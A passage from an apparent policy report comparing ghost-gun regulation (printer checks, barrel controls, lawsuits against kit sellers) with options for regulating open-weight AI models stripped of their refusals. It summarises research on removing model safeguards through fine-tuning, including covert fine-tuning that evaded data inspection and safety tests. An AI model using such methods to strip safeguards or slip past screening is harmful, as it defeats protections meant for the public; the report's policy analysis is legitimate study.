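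New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26-184* (2026) shows that the Court requested a response on 24 September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December the justices had not said whether they would take the case. Edwards notes that a single justice can request a response, so the request is little more than a sign of interest.

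### Would model weights count as speech?

Weights do not fit the categories in these cases. Source code is text that programmers write and read. Weights are numbers set by training, and nobody can predict a model's output by reading 70 billion of them. They are not quite object code either, because they contain no commands. Separate software loads the numbers and does the arithmetic.

Under Krause's factors, a developer's best evidence would be how people use the weights. Interpretability researchers study them to find out how a model works, and a laboratory may publish weights with a paper so that others can check its claims. That resembles the peer review in *Bernstein*. Such evidence would help a university that releases a model for study more than an account that has uploaded 200 compressed copies with the refusals removed. Weidmann, who wrote the automated removal tool, has a political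 reason for his work, but that does not necessarily make the tool a message.

The petitioners' account of gun files would fit weights in one respect, because weights also store information that does nothing until somebody adds software, hardware and a request. But *Junger* depended on programmers reading the code, and Blackman and Flores themselves limit free-speech protection to communication to human beings. A publisher of weights would therefore have to identify people who read them.

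The better argument for protection is that a language model's weights are used to produce sentences, whereas a gun file is used to produce a gun, which is not speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally protect those sentences, largely because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to express themselves. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), reasoning that no person is communicating the particular words a model produces.

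In 2024, Alan Rozenshtein concluded that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Blackman and Flores quote Justice Amy Coney Barrett's remark, in a 2024 case on social media, that an algorithm may simply carry out a person's expressive choice. In the same opinion, she doubted that this would be true if a company left the choice to an AI system. A developer who trained a model to argue for a particular view could rely on her remark, but her doubt would be a problem for one who released a general model and could not predict its answers.

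The wording of a ban would matter as much as the nature of the file. A ban on models that answer questions about poisons would target a subject, and much of their output would be lawful to print in a book. Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, so the government would have to show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means available. The mixed results of the trials on AI and biology would make that hard to prove. A ban on models that can break into computers unaided would be closer to *Corley*, because the harm comes from what the program does, without anyone having to read its output.

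A language model can be both a source of information, like the mushroom book, and a working tool, like the compass. The same weights can explain how a toxin works and write a working attack on a server, and a law that restricts the file restricts both uses. This is the clearest difference between weights and gun files, and it gives a publisher of weights an argument that Defense Distributed never had. It also suggests that a narrow law aimed at models altered for one illegal purpose would be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a general ban on models without safeguards.

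### Britain's offence for tools that make abuse images

The United Kingdom has taken the narrow approach. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence for AI tools. The House of Commons passed the bill that June, and the House of Lords was still examining it at the start of 2026.

Under the bill, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is any program or electronic information made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A related change extends an existing ban on manuals for child abusers to guidance on using AI to make these images.

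British law already banned the images themselves. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. The new offence lets police act against someone who trains the model and passes it on, even if they find no images he made with it.

The words "made or adapted" limit the offence to tools such as an adapter that somebody trained on abuse images. A general image model falls outside it, even if a user could misuse the model, because its developer made it for something else. The offence therefore avoids the problem with banning base models, since the hospital and the ordinary artist lose nothing. It also resembles the federal ban on conversion devices.

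Prosecutors may struggle with models between these cases. Someone who removes every restriction from an image model enables it to produce abuse images along with all other nudity and violence. To prove that he adapted it "for" abuse images, prosecutors would need evidence such as the training data, the name he gave the file and his messages with users, and a careful supplier could leave little of this behind.

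The law on images also made it risky to test what a model could do, because a tester who produced an abuse image would have committed a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised bodies, including AI developers and child-protection groups, carry out such tests. A wider ban on modified models would need a similar exemption, or it would stop people from measuring the problem.

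An American copy of the offence would face constitutional limits that Britain does not have. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real children, though the government may still prosecute people over obscene material and images of identifiable children. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on a 1969 decision about private possession to dismiss a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images in his own home. The judge allowed other charges to go ahead. A ban on supplying the tools would be easier to defend than a ban on possessing them.

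### What hosts remove, and where it goes

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private website can remove models that a legislature might not be able to ban, and it can do so within hours.

Hugging Face prohibits, among other things, sexual material involving children and sexual content made without the subject's consent, and it asks uploaders to label models that are unsuitable for some audiences. It relies heavily on users to report violations. It can put a model behind an access form, disable downloads or delete the page. It does not treat removing a model's refusals as a violation in itself, which is why so many models altered this way stay on the site.

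Hugging Face has occasionally acted against a language model because of the text it produces. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, uploaded GPT-4chan, which he had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. The company first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. People who had already downloaded it shared it elsewhere.

A ban by Civitai, a site for sharing image models and adapters, was a larger test. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, the site banned models designed to imitate real people, which users had often used to make pornography, mostly of women. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to the news outlet 404 Media. The adapters were small, and volunteers organised the transfer within weeks.

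Removal by the original publisher has had a similar result. Runway, which had helped develop the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024. Other users soon posted a copy on the same site, and software that depended on the model needed only the new address.

These cases show that determined users keep their access, but they provide little evidence about everyone else. A search for a banned model on Civitai now fails, and some people who would have used it there will not know where else to look. Nobody appears to have compared total downloads across sites before and after a removal, so the size of that effect is unknown. It could be substantial for language models, because a handful of accounts supply most downloads of modified ones. If a host closed those accounts, casual users would at least have to search again.

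A single host has limited power, however, because deleting a file from Hugging Face does not remove the copies on other platforms or in Ollama's library. The best time for a host to act is probably in the first days after an upload, before repackagers make compressed copies, but a site that waits for user complaints will usually act too late.

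## Controls on printers, chips and fine-tuning services

A ban on gun files leaves copies in circulation, but turning a file into a gun requires a machine. In 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to make 3D printers check each design and refuse to print gun parts. In an Associated Press report on New York's law, Lieb (2026) notes that this approach targets the equipment instead of the people who use it. AI also depends on machines, so a similar law could apply to the graphics cards in home computers, the larger chips in data centres, the companies that rent out those chips, or the services that fine-tune models for customers.

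### New York's printer law

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in May 2026, will forbid anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless the machine checks every design before printing it. The check must stop the machine from making a gun, an unfinished frame or receiver, another major component or a conversion device. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "printer" to include a milling machine that cuts a shape from a digital design.

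The sales ban has not started, and several things have to happen first:

1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, two state agencies and the State University of New York convene a working group. Its members include experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security and gun regulation.
2. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including how well the check must perform and how to make it hard to get around.
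3. If the group decides that the technology is not feasible, it reports that, and the state need not issue any rules until the group changes its mind.
4. Otherwise the state has nine months to issue rules.
5. The sales ban begins one year after the rules come out.

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the ban will start about three years after the law took effect, which fits Lieb's date of 2029 or later.

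The check would compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject any that is too similar. The state may build this library, partly from scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software developers. The state would then hold a large collection of files that it forbids most people to pass on, so the law also requires safeguards against leaks.

Once the ban starts, the attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) also sets a penalty of $5,000 per item, but only for businesses in the gun industry, which presumably excludes most printer shops. A person with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can still buy a printer without the check if the attorney general approves the sale in advance.

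### Washington, Colorado and California

| Law | What it controls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's printer law | Sale of printers and milling machines without a check | Sales ban expected in 2029 or later |
| California AB 2047 | Sale of printers without a check | Signed in September 2026, waiting for an industry standard |
| Washington HB 2320 | Making untraceable guns, and sharing the files | Passed in March 2026 |
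| Washington HB 2321 | Sale of printers and milling machines without a check | Died in March 2026 |
| Colorado HB 26-1144 | Making guns and certain parts with a printer or mill | In force since July 2026 |

Washington considered both approaches but passed only HB 2320, which restricts what people make and which files they share and places no duty on printer manufacturers. Its companion, *House Bill 2321* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), would have required a check on every printer sold after 1 July 2027. The check would have had to withstand "a user with significant technical skill", and manufacturers to swear under penalty of perjury that their machines complied. BillTrack50 (2026) records the bill as dead on 12 March.

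Colorado also does not restrict the machines themselves. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1144* (2026) makes it a misdemeanour to use a printer or a computer-controlled mill to make a gun, an unfinished frame, a large-capacity magazine or a rapid-fire device. A repeat offence is a felony. The bill exempts licensed manufacturers and accredited gunsmithing courses. An earlier version would also have banned distributing the files, but the legislature removed that ban.

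California's AB 2047 began as the strictest of these bills. According to a California Senate analysis, an earlier version would have required manufacturers to vouch for each model by March 2029 and made it a crime to disable the check to make guns. The final version has neither provision. The bill became law on 26 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026).

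In the version he signed, the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027 the state's justice department must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking gun printing. If ASTM has published one that shows blocking is feasible, the department has two years to set its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year after that. The ban could begin as late as mid-2032. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

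Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, thinks ASTM is very unlikely to produce a standard, and without one the law would have no effect. He writes for a 3D-printing trade site and opposes the law, but he is right that California has let a private body decide whether its ban ever starts; New York at least appoints its own experts.

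### Whether the check would work

Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, told ABC7 New York that printers unable to make guns could be "a complete game changer". Colour copiers already block the copying of banknotes by detecting a pattern that central banks print on them. But someone who designs a gun part has no reason to include such a pattern, so a printer has to identify the part by its shape.

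Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes and so has an interest in promoting it, told the Associated Press that the technology is mature and ready for this use. The harder problem is that many gun parts look like ordinary objects. Rory Mir of EFF, the digital-rights group, gives pipes and wall hangers as examples. Even a small error rate would matter, because very few print jobs are for guns. Suppose one job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and the check catches all of those but wrongly rejects one harmless job in 1,000. It would block about ten harmless objects for every gun part.

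Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. He told the Associated Press that the check is "not going to work", although his association supports both states' legislation. To address altered designs, Washington's failed bill would have required the software to look for modified versions of known files and the state to update its library at least once a year. The bill also stated that a check could be useful without catching everything.

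The supporters' best argument is that most would-be gunmakers will give up if the easy method stops working. Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes this as a bet on friction. The popularity of kits that took half an hour to finish suggests that many people did want an easy method. But more than 3 million printers are already in use worldwide, by Decker's count, and none of these laws requires their owners to add a check. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that California exempts existing machines. People can therefore keep their printers, although the law's wording on sales has no exception for second-hand ones.

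Some of the other objections depend on whether the check runs inside the printer, in the separate software that turns a design into printer instructions, or on a remote server. Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* points out that the law requires some manufacturers to work offline because their designs are so sensitive. They couldn't use a remote check, which would also expose other customers' unreleased products and private work. A check inside the printer avoids both problems, but an offline printer's copy of the library would gradually go out of date.

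*Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) describes the whole requirement as surveillance and censorship. Farrar reports a related fear that governments or companies will add protest symbols or copyrighted spare parts to the list once every printer checks designs. Neither state currently plans to do this, and New York's definition covers only guns and gun parts, so a wider list would need a new law.

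Cost is harder to judge because nobody knows what the standards will require. EFF warned that an earlier version of AB 2047 would tie owners to the manufacturer's software and make it risky to resell a printer. Moms Demand Action, a gun-control group, replies that the final law targets future sales of consumer printers and gives manufacturers time to adapt. The law's text is broader than that description, because it exempts only printers used exclusively for film and stage props and leaves any other exceptions to the justice department.

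### California's control on barrels

California has also put controls on gun barrels, which are hard to print. Ordinary printed plastic is bad at withstanding the pressure of a shot, so people who print a frame usually buy a metal barrel. Federal law lets them do so without a background check.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 704 has required a licensed dealer to complete every gun barrel sale in person (California Department of Justice, 2025). The state complained in *Attorney General Bonta Releases Informational Bulletin on New Ghost Gun Laws* that some companies were selling products that let customers skip the background check. From July 2027, dealers must also check that the buyer may legally have a gun and keep a record of the sale. According to GovBuddy's *SB 704* (2025), the fee for each check is up to $5, and a seller who breaks the law can face misdemeanour or felony charges.

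Controlling barrel sales is simpler than a printer check, because dealers already run background checks and no software has to guess what an object is for. Some of the burden falls on lawful owners replacing worn barrels, and people can still buy barrels in states with no such rule. But the control works on printed guns regardless of which file or printer the maker used.

AI has no good equivalent of the gun barrel. A person who wants to strip a model's safeguards needs the base model's weights, which they could never make at home but can download for free. After that they need only a computer, so any further control has to apply to the computer itself or to a company that supplies computing.

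Printer checks also have an advantage over AI controls because every printed gun needs its own print job, so a check that covers half the printers might prevent some guns. A model's safeguards need to be removed only once, so one uncontrolled machine is enough. Nobody has recorded which hardware people use to remove safeguards, so estimates of what each control could reach have to be based on the size of the models and the removal methods.

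### Graphics cards in home computers

A control on gaming graphics cards would in practice reach almost no safeguard removals, even though most modified models are small enough for these cards. Software can compare the shape sent to a printer with a gun part, but a graphics card receives long lists of numbers to multiply, and the arithmetic is much the same whether the user is teaching a model to write medical notes or to stop refusing.

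In February 2021 Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics cards, released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected a common kind of cryptocurrency mining and ran it at half speed. Nvidia did this because miners were buying up the cards that gamers wanted. Within weeks it accidentally published software that switched the limit off, and by May 2022 miners had fully defeated it. Mining should be easier to detect than fine-tuning, since miners repeat one known calculation. Nvidia also wanted the limit to work and controlled both the card and its software, so a regulator would probably do no better.

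A government could restrict who buys the cards instead. Since late 2023, US rules have restricted exports of the fastest gaming cards, including the RTX 4090, to China. The rules don't cover mid-range cards, which are powerful enough for someone to remove safeguards from a small model. To cover those cards, a government would have to restrict a product that millions of people buy to play games.

### Data-centre chips and where they are

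Controls on data-centre chips are much better suited to regulating the training of models than the removal of their safeguards. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so a rule on them could affect nearly all training at that level, but it would miss nearly all removal of safeguards from small models.

The largest open-weight models fall in between. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so just holding it in memory requires at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, or about one server. Few people own such a server, but someone removing the model's safeguards would need it only briefly. These models are a small share of modified models but account for more of the danger, because removing safeguards from a larger model exposes more dangerous capability.

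The main US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. It would give the Commerce Department six months to require a way of verifying the location of advanced chips sold abroad, and exporters would have to report diverted chips. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025. That December, Nvidia said it had built optional location software.

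A trusted server can verify a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to reply to a request. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. That may be enough to tell which country the chip is in.

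Location checks cannot show what a chip is being used for. A chip that never leaves a lawful data centre in Ohio can be used to remove safeguards without breaking the proposed rules. The checks would directly prevent almost no removal, though they might slow the training of new base models in countries under export controls. About half of new modified models start from Chinese base models, so such a slowdown could eventually affect which models people have available to modify.

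### Identity checks by cloud providers

People who lack the hardware for a large model can rent it by the hour from a cloud provider. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would collect details including names, addresses and means of payment, and would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks are based on an order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting duty came from a later order by Joe Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two years after proposing the rule, the department had not issued a final version.

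In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet, as well as to those who buy them.

Identity checks could cover a substantial share of safeguard removals from the largest models, perhaps including most of those done outside established companies and laboratories, where people would usually have to rent computing power. But they would cover only a small share of all removals, since most modified models fit on a home machine. The 2024 proposal would have covered even fewer, because it exempted American customers and did not bind foreign providers.

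A duty to report large training jobs would miss the removal of safeguards. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the models it covered. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model might take 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the threshold is about 25 million times too high to catch it.

An identity check applies to jobs of any size because it is tied to the account. But the provider learns only who the customer is, not what they did, and removing safeguards is generally legal in the United States. The record would help only if investigators already had a reason to look for that customer, perhaps after finding a link between a rented server and an account that uploaded a modified model.

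### Fine-tuning services

Some companies fine-tune models on their own machines, using training data that customers send them. OpenAI offers this for some of its closed models and keeps the modified models on its servers. Other services fine-tune open-weight models and let customers download the result. One is Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025.

Fine-tuning services are the closest AI counterpart to a printer that checks its files, because the provider can read the data before training starts. They need some kind of check. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards.

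Inspecting fine-tuning data has much the same limits as matching gun shapes. A security company may have good reasons to train a model on examples of attacks. Very few jobs are malicious, so even an accurate filter would flag many innocent customers. It would also miss some deliberate removals of safeguards. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues trained GPT-4 on data in which no single example looked harmful. The modified model acted on 99 percent of harmful instructions, and neither data inspection nor safety tests detected the attack.

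Unlike a printer maker, a fine-tuning provider can test the finished product before handing it over. It could give the model the same few hundred dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning. If the original refused 95 percent of them and the new version refuses 20 percent, the provider can hold the model back and ask why. Halawi and colleagues' result suggests that a skilled attacker could pass such a test. The test should be much better at catching customers who weakened a model by accident, most of whom would probably want to know.

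Screening by fine-tuning services could catch only a minority of deliberate safeguard removals. Garcia and colleagues attributed a little over half of the new original modified models to the automated tool, which edits the weights and needs no fine-tuning service. Many people who still fine-tune can do it at home if the model is small. Screening is likely to matter more for very large models, where using a service saves customers from setting up a cluster of rented machines.

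A legal duty to screen would also push some customers towards renting the machines directly, where nobody reads their data, which is a reason to keep the duty light. A short test after each job would cost a provider little. The provider could still return a model without safeguards to a security company that had proved its identity and explained how it would use the model.

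## Legal liability of suppliers

Even if no law required it, a fine-tuning service might test its customers' models if it expected to pay for harm that testing would have prevented. Lawsuits put that kind of pressure on companies that sold gun kits. From 2020 onwards, cities and states sued these companies, and the largest, Polymer80, closed in 2024. The plaintiffs achieved this despite a federal law that protects gun companies from most suits over crimes committed with their products. AI developers have no such protection, but a person harmed by someone using a modified model would still find it harder to win than Los Angeles or Baltimore did.

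### The gun industry's shield

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005 to stop a wave of lawsuits seeking to hold gunmakers liable for shootings. The act bars anyone, including a government, from suing a manufacturer or seller over harm caused by another person's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. The ban covers penalties and court orders as well as damages. It also applies to component parts, so a kit company could in principle claim the protection even while arguing that its product was not yet a gun.

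For guns, however, the Act protects only makers and dealers with a federal licence, and Giffords notes that many kit companies had none. It also has several exceptions, three of which matter here:

- People can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously.
- They can sue a company that knowingly broke a statute on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm (a cause close enough for the law to hold the company responsible).
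- They can sue over a defect in the gun itself, but if the person who fired it committed a crime by doing so, the Act treats that crime as the sole cause.

The kit cases relied mostly on the exception for statutory violations, known as the predicate exception. If a kit is legally a firearm, a company that ships one without a serial number or a background check violates the Gun Control Act. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, made this argument against ten companies in 2022. In February 2024, Judge Jesse Furman let the case proceed against nine of them, citing the sellers' boast that "even a caveman can do this" (Pierson, 2024). On appeal, the Second Circuit sent the case back to him in *New York v. Arm or Ally, LLC* (2026). Furman must now decide product by product which items count as firearms, and reconsider the shield in light of a newer Supreme Court decision.

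A state can also write a statute to fit the exception. New York did this in 2021 with a law that requires gun companies to use reasonable controls over sales and marketing. The Second Circuit upheld the law against a general challenge in July 2025 (*National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*), and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in June 2026 (*National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al. v. Letitia James*, 2026).

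### The suits against Polymer80

Washington, D.C., sued Polymer80 first, in 2020, under consumer protection law. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *AG Racine Wins Judgment Against Ghost Gun Manufacturer Polymer80*, the court found that the company had sold 19 guns directly to city residents and that its website had made false claims for at least 1,198 days, including that residents could legally own its products. The city did not have to link any of the guns to a shooting. The court set penalties for each day the claims stayed up, so they totaled more than $4 million despite the small number of sales.

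Three other cities settled with the company.

| Plaintiff | Sued | Ended | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 2020 | Judgment, August 2022 | $4.04 million |
| Los Angeles | 2021 | Settlement, May 2023 | $5 million, of which the two founders owed $1 million |
| Baltimore | 2022 | Settlement, February 2024 | $1.2 million |
| Philadelphia | 2023 | Settlement, April 2024 | $1.3 million over four years |

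Los Angeles accused Polymer80 of breaking federal and state gun laws. Under the settlement, the company may not sell kits in California without serial numbers and background checks, or let its dealers do so (Los Angeles City Attorney, *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Announces $5 Million Settlement*, 2023). It also had to stop helping Californians who got stuck while building a gun. Baltimore went further, requiring Polymer80 to stop advertising in Maryland, keep its dealers in nearby states from selling to Maryland residents, and send the city quarterly reports of its sales in those states (City of Baltimore, 2024).

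Philadelphia's complaint alleged illegal sales, negligence and public nuisance, a claim that a business has unreasonably harmed the health or safety of a whole community (City of Philadelphia (2023)). It named Polymer80 and JSD Supply, a distributor that ran gun shows. The City of Philadelphia (2024) reports that Polymer80 agreed never to sell or advertise kits in the city and not to sell them in the surrounding counties for four years. JSD Supply agreed to stop selling kits to consumers anywhere in Pennsylvania for four years.

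Private plaintiffs also sued Polymer80. Two Los Angeles sheriff's deputies who were shot in their patrol car in 2020 argued that the shooting was foreseeable because the company knew kits without serial numbers or background checks would attract criminals. The company settled with them (Everytown Law). Polymer80 had one notable success, in Nevada, where it was based. Its chief executive, Loran Kelley Jr., told state lawmakers that their ghost gun law would not work, and the company then won a ruling against it (ProPublica). Nevada's supreme court reversed that ruling in April 2024.

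Polymer80 had stopped trading by August 2024. According to The Trace (2024), Kelley said the company "was getting sued left and right", perhaps twice a month, and had to close to stop losing money. Eric Tirschwell of Everytown, whose lawyers worked on several of the suits, said the suits had shrunk the market and ATF's 2022 rule had shut it down. Both explanations are plausible. Polymer80 might have been able to afford its lawyers if it could still have sold kits freely in most states.

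### Suits against retailers

California's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney sued three other kit sellers, Blackhawk, Glockstore and MDX, in August 2021. They alleged that the companies broke gun laws and told customers that their products were "100% Legal!", when Californians could be prosecuted for finishing one without a state serial number. Giffords' *People of the State of California v. Blackhawk Manufacturing Group, Inc* lists the filings. The judge refused to dismiss the case, but also refused to stop the sales while it continued. In 2024 the companies settled, accepting a ban on selling the kits in California and paying $675,000 in total ($500,000 from Blackhawk, $120,000 from Glockstore and $55,000 from MDX).

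Glockstore had sold Californians enough parts to build more than 12,000 handguns before the suit, so its penalty came to less than $10 a gun. A penalty that small would hardly deter a profitable seller. The ban mattered more, though it came almost three years after the suit began.

Baltimore took its case against a local dealer, Hanover Armory, to trial. In August 2025 a jury awarded the city $62 million, which the City of Baltimore's *Largest Ever Verdict Dealt Against Gun Dealer* (2025) calls a national record. Hanover appealed, and in April 2026 the two sides settled for $2 million. Hanover also agreed to stop selling unserialised kits, to tell the city whenever a prohibited person tries to buy a gun, and to report its sales every year (City of Baltimore (2026)).

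*62 Million Verdict Against Ghost Gun Manufacturer a Landmark Win for Baltimore* (2025) argues that the verdict was possible only because Maryland had banned untraceable guns in 2022. This may overstate the ban's role, since the Supreme Court has held that federal law already covered at least some kits. But a clear state ban makes it much easier to show that a seller knowingly broke a statute.

Insurance may not help a seller much. In December 2025 the Second Circuit ruled that AIG companies did not have to pay for one retailer's defence against ghost gun suits, because the suits alleged only intentional conduct (Bloomberg Law's *AIG Scores Win on Insurance Coverage for ‘Ghost Gun’ Suits* (2025)).

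### Why Mexico lost

In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a suit by Mexico against seven American gunmakers. Mexico argued that the gunmakers had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels, and that this satisfied the predicate exception. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the gunmakers know such sales happen, but held that knowing was not enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes her opinion at length.

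Kagan contrasted two cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an ordinary doctor needed. It was guilty of helping him because it gave him special discounts on his biggest orders and kept supplying him after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), social media companies knew that ISIS supporters used their sites but treated them like other users, and the Court dismissed the claim against the companies. An ordinary merchant becomes responsible for a customer's crime only by taking steps to promote it.

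Mexico's case looked like the one against Twitter. The gunmakers sold to independent wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and Mexico could not name the dealers who broke the law or point to a particular illegal sale. Mexico also complained that the companies had not made serial numbers harder to remove, but federal law did not require them to.

The kit sellers were in a much worse position because of their own conduct. They often shipped directly to the buyer, so their records held names and addresses. James's complaint described products sent to an address where police later arrested a man for threatening his wife and child with a gun. The sellers' advertisements were also evidence of what the product was for and how easy it was to finish. And the defendants were American companies that a court could fine. But most of these cases settled, so higher courts have rarely tested the legal theories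 behind them.

New Jersey is suing Glock over a change that other people make to its pistols after they are sold. Fitting a conversion device to a Glock pistol takes minutes and costs under $20, according to the state's complaint. The state says that Glock knew this and kept the design, although it had shown in Europe that it could make a pistol harder to convert. Glock answers that its pistols are safe as sold and that the criminal who adds the device is the sole legal cause of the harm. Judge Lisa Adubato of the Superior Court of New Jersey let the case proceed in *Platkin v. Glock, Inc* (2025). At that stage she had to assume that the state's facts were true, so Glock may yet win. If New Jersey wins, the reasoning would be useful to anyone suing the developer of a model whose safeguards can be removed in ten minutes.

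### The developer of the base model

Without a law like the 2005 Act to protect AI developers, a plaintiff can sue one for ordinary negligence, which The Volokh Conspiracy notes is not enough against a gunmaker. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm.

Foreseeability should be easy to prove, since developers already know that people remove safeguards. Duty is harder, because American courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for a stranger's crime. A plaintiff would have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless, and then say what a careful developer would have done. Such a developer might have filtered hazardous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or tested before release how easily the safeguards could be removed. The court would weigh the burden of those steps and the benefits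 of an open release against the harm the steps would have prevented.

Causation is probably the biggest obstacle to holding a developer liable. If the attacker could just as easily have downloaded an equally capable model from someone else, the developer can argue that its release made no difference. This argument is weaker for the first developer to release a model with a new dangerous ability.

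Courts have long dealt with people who remove safeguards from machines. In 1980 New York's highest court held that the maker of a moulding machine was not liable after a buyer cut a hole in its safety gate and a worker was injured. In a 1998 case about a meat grinder whose guard an employer had removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of working without the guard, even if it is not liable for the design. Other states give more weight to whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. A warning protects a worker who doesn't know the danger, but it doesn't stop someone who removes a safeguard in order to cause harm.

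A plaintiff could also try product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a dangerous defect without proof of carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) observes that courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product. This is changing. In the Florida case over a teenager's death, the judge let product claims proceed against the chatbot company, Character Technologies, and also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A base model inside somebody else's app is a component in much the same sense. Component suppliers are generally liable only if the part was defective when it left them or if they helped to design the finished product.

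### The modifier, the host and the user

The case against the modifier is stronger than the case against the developer because the modifier acted deliberately. Its strength also depends on what the modifier promised. Someone who fine-tunes a model on malware and sells it on a criminal forum resembles the pharmacy in *Direct Sales*. Someone who uploads an "uncensored" model without comment has removed a safeguard but has not obviously promoted a crime, and many of the people who download it have lawful reasons. No general American law forbids removing a model's refusals, so a plaintiff can't base the case on a statutory violation, as the kit plaintiffs did.

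California has such a statute for gun files. In February 2026 the state sued the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew for distributing code for printed guns. The California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) says they also wrote guides, solicited donations and ran a platform where designers could test and submit new parts. This goes far beyond storing files and resembles the work of an active community of people who modify AI models.

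A host that only stores files has a strong defence in Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. In 2019 Wisconsin's supreme court applied it to Armslist, a website where a man subject to a restraining order had found the gun he used in a mass shooting. A victim's daughter argued that the site's design made illegal sales easy, and she lost. A site that hosts modified models would raise the same defence, and could also argue under *Twitter v. Taamneh* that knowing about some bad users does not amount to helping them. The Section 230 defence is weaker if the host helps to create the file, for instance by modifying or compressing the model, and it does not cover federal crimes or copyright claims.

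Section 230 is less useful to a developer because it protects a service from liability for other people's information, and a model's answer is at least partly the developer's own work. During a 2023 argument in a case about YouTube, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text. A claim about weak safeguards is also a claim about design. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes a suit over social media addiction in which lawyers used a design argument to get around Section 230, leading a California jury to find Meta and YouTube liable.

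The user who commits the crime is the easiest person to hold liable, but police may never find them, and they often cannot pay.

### Suits so far

No court appears to have ordered the developer of an open-weight model to pay for harm that someone caused with a modified version. Most suits over harmful output concern services that a company runs itself. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit in which a family accuses OpenAI of defective and unsafe design after their son's suicide. ABA Journal reports a class action against xAI over sexualised images that its Grok chatbot made from photographs of real women. In these cases, no third party had modified the model.

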